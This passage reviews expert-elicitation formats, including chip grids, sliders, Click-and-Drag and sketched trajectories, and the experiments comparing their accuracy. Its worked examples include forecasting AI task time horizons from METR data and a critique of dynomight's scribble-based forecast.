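Other interfaces do without chips. Crosetto and De Haan (2023), in *How to elicit beliefs when the distribution matters*, describe text boxes as precise but slow, and unwieldy when there are many bins. They find an array of sliders, one per bin, more intuitive, though the user still has to make the total come to 100. In their own tool, Click-and-Drag, the user clicks on a chart to add anchor points and drags them up or down, and the histogram follows. A few points give a rough sketch, and more points add detail. (They designed it to beat the others, so their list of its rivals'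 faults isn't a neutral one. They also ran an accuracy test, which belongs with the other experiments.)

| Tool | What the analyst fixes | What the expert can express |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette, balls and bins | Range, bins, usually 20 chips | Skew, gaps and two peaks, in steps of 5% |
| Distribution Builder | Range, bins, height of the grid, often 100 markers | The same shapes, in steps of 1% |
| Text boxes or slider array | Range and bins | The same shapes, in finer steps if the analyst allows them |
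| Click-and-Drag | Range and bins | The same shapes, first as a sketch and then in detail |
| One movable curve | Range and family of curves | A centre and a width, sometimes a skew |

None of the tools with bins can record certainty about an exact value. An expert who puts all twenty chips in the bin for 4 to 8 years is sure that the value lies in that range, but has expressed no view about where in the range it falls.

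### Moving one smooth curve

With the last tool in the table, the expert adjusts a ready-made curve until it looks right. In an early example of this idea, Chaloner, Church and colleagues (1992) used dynamic graphical displays to help express beliefs as a distribution, in *Graphical elicitation of a prior distribution for a clinical trial*. The forecasting platform Metaculus has also offered forecasters a smooth curve to adjust. Crosetto and De Haan say this method is fast but allows a limited range of shapes and demands statistical knowledge.

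Piccolotto, Öztank and colleagues describe an experiment with sliders for the mean and variance of a bell curve in *Towards Visualization-Supported Uncertainty Elicitation*. The usual objection to asking for means and variances is weaker when the curve is on the screen, since users can ignore the word "variance" and adjust the curve until it looks right. The restriction on shape is more serious. On an axis of plain years, a symmetric bell curve with the robotics expert's median of 5 and 90% quantile of 15 gives a 26% chance that the robot arrived before the interview. A logarithmic axis fixes this, but a single-peaked curve still can't represent the view of an expert who allows for a regulatory ban. With chips, that expert can leave a gap in the middle and put two chips at the far end.

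The second peak can still disappear when the analyst fits a curve. SHELF's menu now includes a skewed normal curve and mirror-image families for beliefs with the opposite skew. PreliZ, a Python library with its own roulette grid, selects five families by default. None of these curves can fit two separate humps. To keep both humps, the analyst has to keep the histogram or fit a separate curve to each scenario.

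### What twenty chips can record

Wider bins and fewer chips make the task simpler but reduce resolution, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* notes. Suppose the robotics expert's belief is exactly the lognormal with a median of 5 years and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.786.

| Years until the robot arrives | Belief | Exact number of chips | Spare chip in the last bin | Spare chip in the first bin |
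|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 12% | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2–4 | 27% | 5.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4–8 | 34% | 6.7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8–16 | 21% | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Over 16 | 7% | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. If the expert rounds every stack to the nearest whole chip, one chip is left over. Arithmetic alone slightly favors putting it in the first bin. But an expert who wants to show that the wait could be long will probably put it in the last bin, and the recorded chance of waiting more than 16 years will then be 10% instead of 7%.

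Curve fitting partly corrects this, because the curve has to compromise between four points. With the spare chip in the last bin, the best-fitting lognormal has a median of 5.4 years and a 9% chance of more than 16 years. With the chip in the first bin, the median is 4.7 years and the chance is 6%. The expert may have no opinion about where this chip belongs, yet moving it from the first bin to the last raises the median by about eight months and the 99% quantile from 29 years to 34.

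Rakow and colleagues compared 20 chips with 33 and found no systematic effect on the answers. This suggests that using fewer chips doesn't bias the results, but rounding errors raise some bins and lower others, so they could largely cancel out in a comparison of averages. For most purposes, 20 chips are enough for the middle of a distribution, but each chip represents 5%, so they can't record smaller probabilities. The expert's probability of a wait of more than 30 years is about 1%, and a separate bin for it would have to show either 0% or 5%. If the tail matters, the facilitator should use 100 markers or ask for that probability directly.

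### The last bin

SHELF's roulette grid has no open-ended bins such as "over 16 years", because its columns all have the same width and stop at the upper limit. An analyst who wants doubling bins can collect the chips on paper and type the cumulative probabilities into SHELF's general screen. Drawing the bins at equal width on the sheet is probably harmless, since Rakow and colleagues found that making the printed widths proportional to the numbers made no systematic difference.

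The analyst also has to decide what a chip in the highest filled bin implies about values beyond it. The manual for SHELF's *roulette* function gives an example in which one of 20 chips is in the highest filled bin, from 70 to 80. Under one setting, the software records no chance of exceeding 80. Under the other, it records only a 5% chance of exceeding 70, and the fitted curve determines how that 5% is spread. The second setting is safer for a technology date, because an expert who puts one chip in the last bin usually means that dates in it are unlikely and has not ruled out later ones.

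If the analyst keeps the histogram instead, they must choose an end point for the last bin that no expert provided, and this choice can dominate the mean. For the allocation of 2, 5, 7, 4 and 2 chips, with each bin's probability spread evenly, the mean wait is about 8 years if the last bin ends at 40 and about 11 if it ends at 100. The end point doesn't affect the median as long as fewer than half of the chips are in the open bin.

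Experts also need to know whether "over 16 years" includes "never". Someone who thinks the robot may never arrive should have a separate bin for that, and the analyst can then fit a curve to the remaining chips. Splitting the tail into several bins can change the answer. In a small experiment in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), participants gave an end category an average probability of 7.7% when it was whole and 10.4% when it was split in two.

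Empty bins are ambiguous too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Dietary reference values for sodium* illustrates roulette with an axis from 5 to 13 and chips only between 6 and 12, and interprets this as a 100% probability that the value lies between 6 and 12. But according to Oakley's help text for SHELF, the fitted curve will spread some probability from neighbouring bins over the empty ones. That suits an expert who left a bin empty because 1% was too little for a chip, but not one who thought those values were impossible, so the facilitator has to ask which the expert meant.

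### Chips that don't describe a belief

An expert can easily complete the roulette method without thinking about probability. Someone who has seen bell curves in textbooks may stack the chips into one because it looks proper. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) warns that experts need enough statistical knowledge to arrange the blocks into an appropriate distribution. This seems to conflict with the drug developers' view that roulette is the intuitive option, but they can both be right, because chips are easy to place even when the resulting shape doesn't reflect what the expert believes.

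Unequal bins make the problem worse. In the allocation above, the expert's density peaks at 2.7 years, but the tallest stack covers 4 to 8 years, partly because that bin is twice as wide as the one before it. An expert who assumes the tallest stack belongs at the most likely time, just under three years, will put too many chips between 2 and 4. The facilitator can use bets to expose this error, as with quartiles. Here the expert put seven chips before four years and six after eight, so the facilitator can ask whether a time under four years really seems slightly more likely than one over eight.

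Sometimes an expert can give only an upper limit. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) describes a procedure that allows for this when eliciting how much a treatment's effect varies from study to study. The facilitator first asks whether the expert judges some values more likely than others and can show this with chips. If not, the analysts take a published distribution and cut it off at the expert's maximum, which is better than pressing the expert to place chips without a basis for doing so.

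Other experts fill only one or two bins. SHELF's tool for several experts needs at least three non-empty bins to fit a curve, because two filled bins give only one point on the cumulative curve, and infinitely many lognormals pass through it. Usually the bins are too wide relative to the expert's uncertainty. The facilitator can split the filled bins into narrower ones and ask the expert to place the chips again.

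*Dealing with Imperfect Elicitation Results* (Schoot, Griffioen and Winter, 2021) gives the most detailed published advice on untidy results. The researchers asked 36 senior academics in the Netherlands what percentage of PhD candidates in their faculty would try to publish in each of three scenarios, one of which involved probably fabricated data. Each academic placed 20 stickers on a printed axis for each scenario, which gave 108 distributions. The researchers used 102 of these, and only 23 could go into SHELF without adjustment. Some participants ran out of time, and some had hands too large for the stickers.

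When stickers overlapped or formed a cloud, the researchers measured the height of the top sticker at each point. When participants had written their own numbers on the axis, the researchers rescaled it to match. They stretched outlying stickers into wider, flatter blocks with the same total probability, and filled gaps by adding imaginary stickers halfway between the neighbouring stacks. Filling a gap is reasonable if the participant ran out of time, but wrong if the gap was deliberate. Some participants put every sticker on a single value, typically zero. The interviewer explained what this implied, and if the participants stood by their answer, the researchers gave 99% of the probability to the first tenth of a percentage point and 1% to the next, because SHELF doesn't accept a single value.

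They discarded the other six. Three came from one participant who had misread the axis, a mistake discovered only after the interview. Another had two peaks, which the beta distribution they were fitting couldn't reproduce. That participant may have expressed a clear belief, and a histogram would have preserved it. Schoot and colleagues prefer digital versions that show the fitted curve and let the expert approve it immediately. Software would have prevented the overlapping stickers, and immediate feedback might have revealed the misread axis, although many of the academics said placing stickers was fun.

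## Sketching future trajectories

Quantile questions and chips both treat the arrival of a technology as a single unknown number. People who follow a technology closely often picture its progress as a line on a chart, which may keep rising at its present pace, speed up or stall. In a trajectory sketch, the expert draws such lines and the analyst works out the probabilities from them.

### From curves to probabilities

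The analyst plots the past measurements, leaves space to the right of them and draws a horizontal line at the threshold of interest. For AI time horizons, the threshold might be one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from the latest measurement, the expert draws one possible future trajectory to the edge of the chart, which is 2050 in this example. The software hides that curve and the expert draws another. The expert should treat each curve as a random sample from their beliefs, so if they think steady growth is three times as likely as a long stall, they should draw steady growth about three times as often.

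Suppose the expert draws ten curves, which cross the line in 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2041 and never. Four of the ten have crossed by the end of 2030, so the recorded chance of crossing by then is 40%. It rises to 60% a year later, which puts the median in 2031. It reaches 90% in 2041 and stays there because the tenth curve never crosses.

The analyst has to count that tenth curve, because leaving it out would raise the chance by 2036 from 80% to 89% (eight out of nine). "Never" is also a slight exaggeration, since the chart shows only that the curve hasn't crossed by 2050.

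Ten curves give only a rough probability, even if the expert samples perfectly. An expert who believes the chance is 40% will draw between two and six early curves about nine times in ten, so the recorded probability could easily be 20% or 60%. With 50 curves, the corresponding range is about 30% to 50%. Chips don't have this sampling error, because the expert places them deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

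The drawing tool can introduce errors. *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data* (2023) describes a study in which people extended COVID-19 charts with a mouse. The researchers chose this method because ready-made lines might have primed the participants. But their tool accepted only forward movement, so when someone's mouse slipped backwards, the line jumped almost vertically. In a technology forecast, a jump like that could carry a curve over the threshold years too early. The expert should be able to review each finished curve and redraw it.

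### What separate quantiles leave out

Two experts can give the same quantiles for the time horizon at the end of 2027 and at the end of 2029 but disagree about how the two are related. Suppose the first thinks that progress that starts fast will stay fast, while the second thinks a fast year says little about the next one. If AI does unexpectedly well in 2027, the first expert should raise the forecast for 2029 by more than the second. Their quantiles don't show this difference, but their sketches do, because the first expert's curves fan out and the second's keep crossing each other.

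An analyst can use this link between years to update the forecast later. Suppose five of the ten curves above are over 300 hours at the end of 2027, and four of those five reach a working year by 2030. If the real horizon is over 300 hours at the end of 2027, the analyst can set aside the other five curves, and the chance of a working year by 2030 rises from 40% to 80%. Five curves are too few to trust the 80% figure, but an expert who had given only quantiles for each year would have to repeat the whole interview to update the forecast.

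Sketches can also record plateaus. A chip placed on 2041 could mean either slow growth throughout or a stall at 100 hours that lasts a decade before growth resumes. A company deciding whether to build data centres would want to know which the expert meant, because it would notice the stall within a year or two.

The analyst can also use one set of curves for several thresholds, by drawing lines at a month, a year and ten years and counting the crossings of each. A rising curve can't reach a year before it reaches a month, so the curves rule out a contradiction that an expert could make when answering separate questions. Each curve also shows the waiting time between any two thresholds it crosses. Subtracting one median date from another may not give the median waiting time, because the median curve may differ between thresholds.

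A related method is quicker but captures less information. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes the "Line + Cone" method for beliefs about how two quantities are related, in which the user draws one central trend and then the uncertainty around it. If an expert did the same for a forecast, the cone would show how uncertain the expert is at each date, but not whether a path near the top of the cone in 2027 stays there.

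Experts who are free to draw any curve may still draw nearly straight lines. In *Reconstructing Experiences through Sketching* (2009), people drew free-hand curves of how their experiences had changed over time, and the researchers classed 44 of the 74 curves as roughly linear and only four as non-linear. Those curves showed memories, and someone picturing the future of AI may have more reason to draw a bend. But if an expert draws ten nearly straight lines, the facilitator should ask whether the expert really thinks progress could not stall.

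### Fifty scribbles about AI

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight tried the method on METR's data in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*. The post was a response to AI 2027, a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive as early as 2027. One of AI 2027's models extrapolates time horizons. Its developers reasoned that an AI able to complete long enough tasks could carry out AI research itself, and that AGI would follow soon after. They put the necessary task length between one month and ten years, at a success rate of 80%. An AI's horizon is shorter at this rate than at the usual 50%.

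Dynomight plotted the 80% horizons of AIs from the previous six years, scribbled 50 curves that seemed like plausible futures, and counted crossings. The table gives the resulting dates and, in brackets, the approximate share of all 50 curves that had crossed by each date. The post does not include the bracketed figures.

| Task length | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Curves that cross by 2050 |
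|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2028.7 (9%) | 2032.3 (47%) | 2039.3 (85%) | 94% |
| 1 year | 2029.5 (9%) | 2034.8 (44%) | 2041.4 (79%) | 88% |
| 10 years | 2029.2 (5%) | 2037.7 (27%) | 2045.0 (49%) | 54% |

The brackets are needed because the percentiles evidently count only the curves that cross. If just 54% of the curves reach ten years by 2050, 90% of them can't have reached it by 2045. This also explains why the 10th percentile is earlier for ten-year tasks than for one-year tasks, since only the faster curves reach ten years. Excluding the other curves makes little difference for the one-month threshold. For ten-year tasks, it repeats the mistake of leaving out the tenth curve on a larger scale. The table appears to give a median of 2037.7, but the median over all 50 curves falls between 2045 and 2050.

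### The case against a formal model

Dynomight tried sketching because of doubts about what the mathematics in AI 2027 contributed. People distrust an intuitive forecast because someone made up the numbers. A formal model also contains made-up numbers, but they are harder to argue with because they pass through equations first. Dynomight thinks a model is worth building when its subject follows well-understood rules that have complicated consequences. The climate meets both conditions, and nobody can work out in their head how clouds, sea ice and land use interact. The number of countries with nuclear weapons doesn't follow well-understood rules. A model of it would have to cover the politics of much of the world, and dynomight would rather trust a talented forecaster who starts from the past rate of increase and adjusts it.

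A detailed model of AI progress would have separate variables for money, computing power, data and algorithms. AI 2027's time-horizon model, as dynomight describes it, basically has one variable, the best METR score at each date, and encodes little firm knowledge except that the score will probably rise. Dynomight thinks the equations made AI 2027's argument look weaker than it was. Anyone who accepts that 80% success on one-year tasks would mean AGI is imminent should expect AGI soon unless progress slows, whether or not the equations are flawed.

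Later work on the model supports part of this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to AI 2027's models, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did, in significant part because its developers expected less acceleration of AI research before that point. The METR researcher who gave 2030 as the trend's date for one-month tasks also pointed out that changing one setting, how much harder each successive doubling gets, can move the model's date between 2028 and 2050. The date therefore depends largely on a judgement about the shape of the curve, and a sketch makes that judgement visible.

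But dynomight goes too far in calling the assumptions behind the scribbles completely legible. The curves show what dynomight expects but not why. When the AI 2027 model's developers changed their minds, they could say which assumption had changed and how far that moved the date. Someone who changes their mind about research speed-ups after drawing 50 curves has to draw them again. A facilitator can recover some of the reasons by picking a few curves and asking what would have to happen for AI to follow each one.

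### Do the curves match the belief?

When readers returned to the forecast in 2026, one who had tried the tool suspected that people spread their lines evenly across the possible futures. There may be dozens of ways for progress to be fast, but after drawing one fast line, it feels a little silly to draw ten more on top of it. An expert who sees a 50% chance of a crossing by 2030, but draws ten curves crossing two years apart from 2028 to 2046, will record a 20% chance.

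Dynomight replied that the tool had shown only one line at a time so that each could be a fresh sample. The reader had used the same tool and still kept thinking about the earlier lines. Hiding the curves therefore isn't enough, and the facilitator also has to explain that repeats are welcome. Dynomight accepted the more general point that a set of lines might not represent the beliefs of the person who drew them, and gave the example that the scribbles had allowed too little chance of acceleration.

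The original post called it plausible that the recent acceleration would continue, but the table shows that Dynomight drew few lines that reflected this. In mid-2025 the best AIs had an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes, so reaching a working month of 167 hours would take a little over nine doublings. Getting there by 2032.3 means one doubling about every nine months, which is slower than the seven-month trend that METR had published. Even the 10th percentile, 2028.7, requires only one every four months. By early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about 3.5 months, and METR's November measurement is close to that.

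The forecast hasn't failed yet. The reader who objected to the method thought the dates were fine, and calculated that an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026, doubling every six months, would pass one calendar month (720 hours) in April 2030. With METR's shorter working month, the date is early 2029, still well inside dynomight's range. If the horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, the date is early 2028, before the 10th percentile. But METR's 3.6-month figure is for 50% horizons, and the 80% horizon may grow at a different rate. Other forecasters, including Cotra, erred in the same direction, so the sketching may not be the cause.

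Another reader asked why someone who already thinks there is a 40% chance that the trend continues and a 10% chance that it stalls should turn those numbers into lines and then turn the lines back into numbers. The reader couldn't see how anyone would pick a future without first having the probabilities. Dynomight finds it much easier to imagine one possible future than to say how likely a given horizon is by a given date, and didn't see how anyone would state a probability distribution over all possible curves.

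Both may be describing their own minds correctly. For the second reader, sketching would only add noise to numbers they already had. An experiment could show how many experts resemble each reader, but there appears to be no controlled test of experts drawing many future curves. Researchers have tested related methods. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* traces the practice of asking for example values instead of summaries back to a comparative study by Winkler, and describes a method by Casement and Kahle in which experts choose among pictures of hypothetical future data. *PriorWeaver* mentions an interface that builds a distribution from values the user enters one at a time. None of these methods involves an expert drawing the path of a technology over decades.

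### How well people extend a line by eye

Psychologists have often tested how well people extend a data series with a single best guess. These experiments show how individual sketched curves are likely to go wrong, but not whether a set of them has the right spread.

Plotting the data is a good first step. Harvey and Bolger (1996), in *Graphs versus tables*, showed people 44 series of 20 points, half as graphs and half as tables, and asked them to forecast the next two points. Theocharis et al. (2018) report that graphs led to better forecasts when the data had a trend, in line with most earlier studies.

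The type of graph also affects forecasts. In *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2024), over 4,000 people forecast eight further points of a series with a trend, and bar charts led to lower forecasts than lines or points. *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy* describes three experiments with data that had no trend, where the best forecast was the average. People's forecasts were too close to the last point, and joining the points with a line made this worse. The same happened when people gave intervals or whole distributions. Time horizons do have a trend, so this result may not apply to them, but plotting them as separate dots has no downside.

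When a series has a trend, people usually continue it at a reduced rate. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, describe this "trend damping", which makes forecasts too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. The usual explanation is that people anchor on the average of recent values and don't adjust far enough. Another is that people have learned from experience that trends tend to flatten out, in which case damping is sometimes wise. Dynomight's middle curve, slower than the published trend, looks like damping, but it could equally reflect a considered view. The post's one reason for expecting a slowdown is that companies might stop spending ever larger sums on training.

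People sketching by eye may also make a small error in the other direction, slightly exaggerating the past trend before damping its continuation. The evidence comes from "You Draw It", a feature that the New York Times introduced in 2015, in which readers drew their guess about a statistic and then compared it with the facts. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022) turned it into a research tool in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*. When people drew a line through scattered points, its slope was closer to that of the first principal component, the line that minimises perpendicular distances to the points, than to that of the regression line, which is less steep.

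Exponential growth causes the largest errors. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends precisely and with almost no bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. This happened whether they typed a number or pointed to a place on the chart, so answering on the chart does not remove the bias by itself. The underestimation was smaller when the chart had a logarithmic axis, on which exponential growth is a straight line, when it showed a clean curve instead of noisy points, and when people knew more mathematics.

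Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, ran a similar test in April 2020, when epidemic curves were in the news daily. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, the estimates were about right for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day. With a linear axis, they were too low, and for faster outbreaks they were worse when the axis ran to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which made early growth look flat. The range of a logarithmic axis made no difference.

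An experiment discussed in LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) suggests the opposite. According to Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020), only 41% of people who saw a logarithmic chart could correctly say which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with 84% of those who saw a linear one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, argue that linear and logarithmic axes suit different tasks. They gave 95 students in Vilnius charts of invented COVID-19 cases. On the linear chart, 86% read a value correctly, compared with 42% on the logarithmic one, where many read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500 instead of about 300. But when asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic chart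 and 60% with the linear one. When asked to predict a number, the linear group went too low and the logarithmic group too high. These results explain the LSE group's reading errors better than its poor predictions, although predicting a number also requires reading the axis.

Sketching avoids most of that difficulty because the expert draws the line and the software reads the value. The experiment closest to a real sketch is in *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale* (Robinson, 2022), where people drew their forecasts with "You Draw It". They clearly underestimated fast exponential growth on a linear axis and did better on a logarithmic one. However, Robinson also found that people were less accurate at reading large values off the logarithmic axis. A sketching chart should therefore use a logarithmic axis and label its thresholds in words, such as "one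 working month", so that the expert doesn't have to work out what a height means.

People may still make the error that dynomight admitted when the axis is logarithmic. In all these growth experiments, the correct line on such an axis was straight or bent slightly downwards. If AI's doubling time keeps shrinking, the correct line bends upwards, as ordinary exponential growth does on a linear axis, and people may underestimate it for the same reason. Nobody has tested this with time horizons. Noise makes extrapolation harder still. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a study in which students were slow to notice real shifts in a series and also extrapolated from random fluctuations. An expert looking at a few recent data points could make either mistake.

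One reader suggested that dynomight draw on both kinds of axis, but the experiments give little reason to expect better forecasts from the linear one. Having the software display the doubling time implied by each finished curve would probably help more. An expert who sees "nine months" beside the middle curve, and knows that the published trend is seven, can decide whether they really expect a slowdown.

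## Experiments comparing the accuracy of the formats

In 2014, Dan Goldstein, who helped to create the Distribution Builder, and David Rothschild reported the clearest advantage for a graphical format. They recruited 619 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and asked them to imagine a huge bag of ping-pong balls, each with a number from 1 to 10. For one minute, participants watched the numbers of 100 balls flash past. They then imagined that someone put the balls back, mixed them and drew another 100.

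Participants saw a sample and then predicted a new draw, in one of five versions of the task with roughly 120 participants each. Some stacked 100 virtual balls in ten columns to show what they expected the new draw to look like. Others pictured the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and typed the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th, which amounts to stating seven quantiles. The rest gave only a mean or a pair of bounds. The researchers could score every answer because the best prediction of the new draw is the sample the person has just seen.

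| Measure, on the scale from 1 to 10 | Typed quantiles | Quantiles read off the histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of one answer | 2.09 | 0.94 |
| Answers exactly right | 26% | 49% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 33% | 11% |
| Average error of the group's mean answer | 1.47 | 0.78 |

The typed answers were too close to the middle of the scale. When the correct value rose by one unit, the typed answers rose by only about half a unit, compared with 0.91 units for the histograms. Typed means also had errors 70% larger than those of means calculated from the histograms.

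Much of this advantage came from preventing crossed answers, which about 60% of the people who typed quantiles gave. When Goldstein and Rothschild discarded those people, the typed answers had an average error only 26% larger than the histogram's, so about four-fifths of the gap had disappeared. The mean answers of the two groups were then equally accurate. The whole gap matters to someone running an online survey, who would otherwise have to throw away most of the responses. In an interview, the facilitator would notice a crossed answer and ask about it, so the smaller gap is more relevant. (Even that comparison is generous to typing, because it keeps only the careful typists but everyone who used the histogram.)

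The researchers also tested whether the order of the numbers mattered. They showed each set of 100 numbers in one of two random orders, which should make no difference to a prediction. The average typed quantile differed by 1.2 units between the two orders, or 0.6 after the researchers removed the crossed answers, while the average from the histograms differed by 0.4. But with only about ten people per order for each set, the averages would differ by chance, especially in the format with more scattered answers. A rough calculation from the error figures gives an expected chance difference of about 0.7 units for typing and 0.3 for the histogram, so order may have mattered much less than the raw comparison suggests.

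Goldstein and Rothschild think people remembered the numbers well and lost accuracy when they had to turn the memory into statistics. They consider the possibility that the histogram corrected bad memories, but doubt that it could have done so on ten measures at once. Another explanation for part of the result is that the histogram matched the form in which people had received the evidence. They had watched balls with different values go by, and in the histogram they entered how many there would be of each value. To type a quantile, they had to sort 100 remembered balls in their heads. A robotics expert forecasting when robots will be able to wire a house has no such sample to remember, so the histogram wouldn't have this advantage.

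The experiment changed both what people had to judge and how they entered it. Goldstein and Rothschild proposed a follow-up in which people would build a histogram and then state its quantiles. If they still got the quantiles wrong with the histogram in front of them, the difficulty would lie in the quantile questions.

### Copying a shape against the clock

Crosetto and De Haan removed memory and belief from the task by showing participants a target histogram and having them copy it with one of four tools: text boxes, sliders, a movable curve modelled on Metaculus's, or their own Click-and-Drag. The 372 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each copied 24 targets. These ranged from a plain bell shape to an erratic shape with two peaks, and had 7, 15 or 30 bins. Participants had 45 seconds for each of the first twelve targets and 15 seconds for each of the rest, and a perfect copy earned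 20 cents.

Click-and-Drag produced the most accurate copies overall, beating sliders by 0.41 standard deviations, the movable curve by 0.56 and text boxes by 0.59. It was also quicker: on the 15-second targets, its users had reached an accuracy of 20 out of 100 after five seconds, while people using sliders or text boxes were at about 3.

The time limits made typing especially hard. With 30 text boxes, a participant had 1.5 seconds per box under the 45-second limit and half a second under the 15-second limit. Crosetto and De Haan say that their result comes mainly from the targets with many bins, where sliders and text boxes did worst compared with Click-and-Drag. An expert who fills in six boxes during an interview does not have this problem. The experiment is therefore a good reason to use Click-and-Drag in a quick survey with many bins, but a weak reason to replace typed numbers in an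 interview.

The movable curve can't have two peaks, which was a disadvantage because some of the targets did. But it also lost on the symmetric targets, where its shape was suitable, and won only when the target was erratic and people had 15 seconds. It began as a bell curve that already earned some money, so its users gave up less money by doing nothing. All but two of them left more than three of the 24 targets almost untouched. Among the people who had kept working, Click-and-Drag still beat sliders and text boxes, by 0.40 and 0.32 standard deviations. The two curve users who had kept working did about as well as the average Click-and-Drag user.

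Participants could see the target on the screen, but their average accuracy never went much above 80, even on the simplest targets. At an accuracy of 80, the copy and the target differ by a total of about 20 percentage points across the bins. An online survey with a strict time limit could therefore misrecord beliefs that respondents hold quite clearly.

### Markers against sliders

Crosetto and De Haan couldn't include the Distribution Builder, but Hu and Simmons (2024) compared it with sliders in *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*, which reports ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. With both tools, people spread probability over the same bins, so any difference in the results must come from how they enter their answers.

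In seven of the studies the correct answer was a whole distribution, so the researchers could measure the error in each bin. The table shows some of these errors as a percentage of the error from giving every bin the same amount.

| Study and true shape | Distribution Builder | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, symmetric | 60% | 67% |
| Study 1, long tail on the left | 82% | 88% |
| Study 1, long tail on the right | 82% | 76% |
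| Study 2, long tail on the left | 96% | 107% |
| Study 2, long tail on the right | 90% | 88% |
| Study 5, symmetric | 210% | 225% |
| Study 5, long tail on the right | 99% | 108% |

The Distribution Builder was usually more accurate, but neither tool performed especially well. In several rows of the table, a person who ignored the evidence and gave every bin the same amount would have done about as well as the average participant, or better. The symmetric distribution in Study 5 was fairly flat, which made equal amounts hard to beat there. Changing from sliders to markers typically reduced the error by less than a tenth.

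Sliders were more accurate in some studies when the true distribution had most of its probability in the first few bins and a long tail to the right. Hu and Simmons attribute this to which bins people fill in first. In one condition of Study 4, 81% of slider users started with one of the first two bins, compared with 67% of Distribution Builder users. Slider users then tended to put too much probability in the early bins, which helps when most of it belongs there.

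Study 10 tested this explanation by reversing the order of the sliders. The measure of error was the largest gap between each participant's cumulative curve and the true one. For distributions with a long left tail, the average gap was 0.22 with ordinary sliders, 0.18 with reversed sliders and 0.19 with the Distribution Builder. For distributions with a long right tail, it was 0.23 with reversed sliders and 0.20 with each of the other two formats. The error therefore depended on how the distribution looked on the screen. If the bins are dates, sliders that start with the earliest date could lead experts to forecast a technology's arrival too early.

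Practising with the Distribution Builder seems to help people use sliders. In Study 2, everyone used both tools, and the sliders' overall disadvantage disappeared among people who had used the Distribution Builder first. The results of Study 3 were similar but less clear. A facilitator who has to use sliders could let the expert practise with markers beforehand.

### Simulated patients and trained participants

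Participants in these online studies worked alone, with little or no training. Researchers in a UK health-research programme on structured elicitation gave people more help and found a much smaller difference between formats. They recruited 72 University of York students, mostly undergraduates, who had a health background or were in clinical training. Their protocol, *Design of the experiments*, explains that they avoided general-knowledge questions because a poor answer about the distance to Mars, for example, doesn't show whether the person knows little about Mars or struggles to express uncertainty.

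In one experiment, students played a game set in a clinic. On each simulated day, the student chose one of two pills, gave it to between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many got better. At the end of the game, the student gave a distribution for the share of all patients whom the better pill would help. The researchers knew what evidence each student had seen, so they could use Bayes' theorem to calculate what the distribution should have been. Each student played four games, using bisection in two and chips in two. The software also told students what their answers implied and let them revise those answers.

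Neither method made the students' estimates systematically too high or too low. Their distributions often had the wrong width, but this depended far more on the evidence than on the format. In games with 25 days of consistent results, the distributions were typically almost four times too wide, and bisection produced the wider one more often than chips did. In games with ten days of erratic results, they were typically half as wide as they should have been, and the two methods did equally badly. The predictions in the protocol were that bisection would be more accurate with plentiful evidence and less accurate with scarce evidence, but the scores for overall accuracy varied too much to support either.

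This makes it more plausible that Goldstein and Rothschild's histogram was more accurate largely because it prevented misunderstandings. The York students had training, gave only three quartiles and bounds, and could correct their answers, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes with bisection. The experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Goldstein and Rothschild asked people how often they expected to see each number, whereas the York students had to say how uncertain they were about a single proportion.

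People using chips may be more willing to change their minds than people using bisection. In another experiment in the programme, the researchers showed students an invented summary of other people's answers. Of the 35 students using chips, 20 revised their own distributions, compared with 12 of the 37 using bisection. In a real group, this willingness could help or hurt accuracy, depending on whether the group is right.

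In *Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions*, Barrera-Causil, Correa and Marmolejo-Ramos (2019) seem to show that a non-graphical method was more accurate than a graphical one. They showed 33 students in Colombia a rapid sequence of numbers and images and asked what percentage of the time the number one had appeared. Fifteen students answered through bets. If a student would pay up to $30 for a bet that pays $100 when the percentage falls in a given range, the computer records a probability of 30% for that range. The other 18 students used a grid to mark how certain they were of each possible percentage. The grid's vertical axis had words instead of numbers.

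The group averages were 73% for betting and 71% for the grid, a difference that could easily be chance. Barrera-Causil and colleagues call betting more precise because its users' answers typically lay 3 percentage points from the middle of the group, compared with 7.5 for the grid. Closer agreement between people doesn't show that each person's distribution had the right width.

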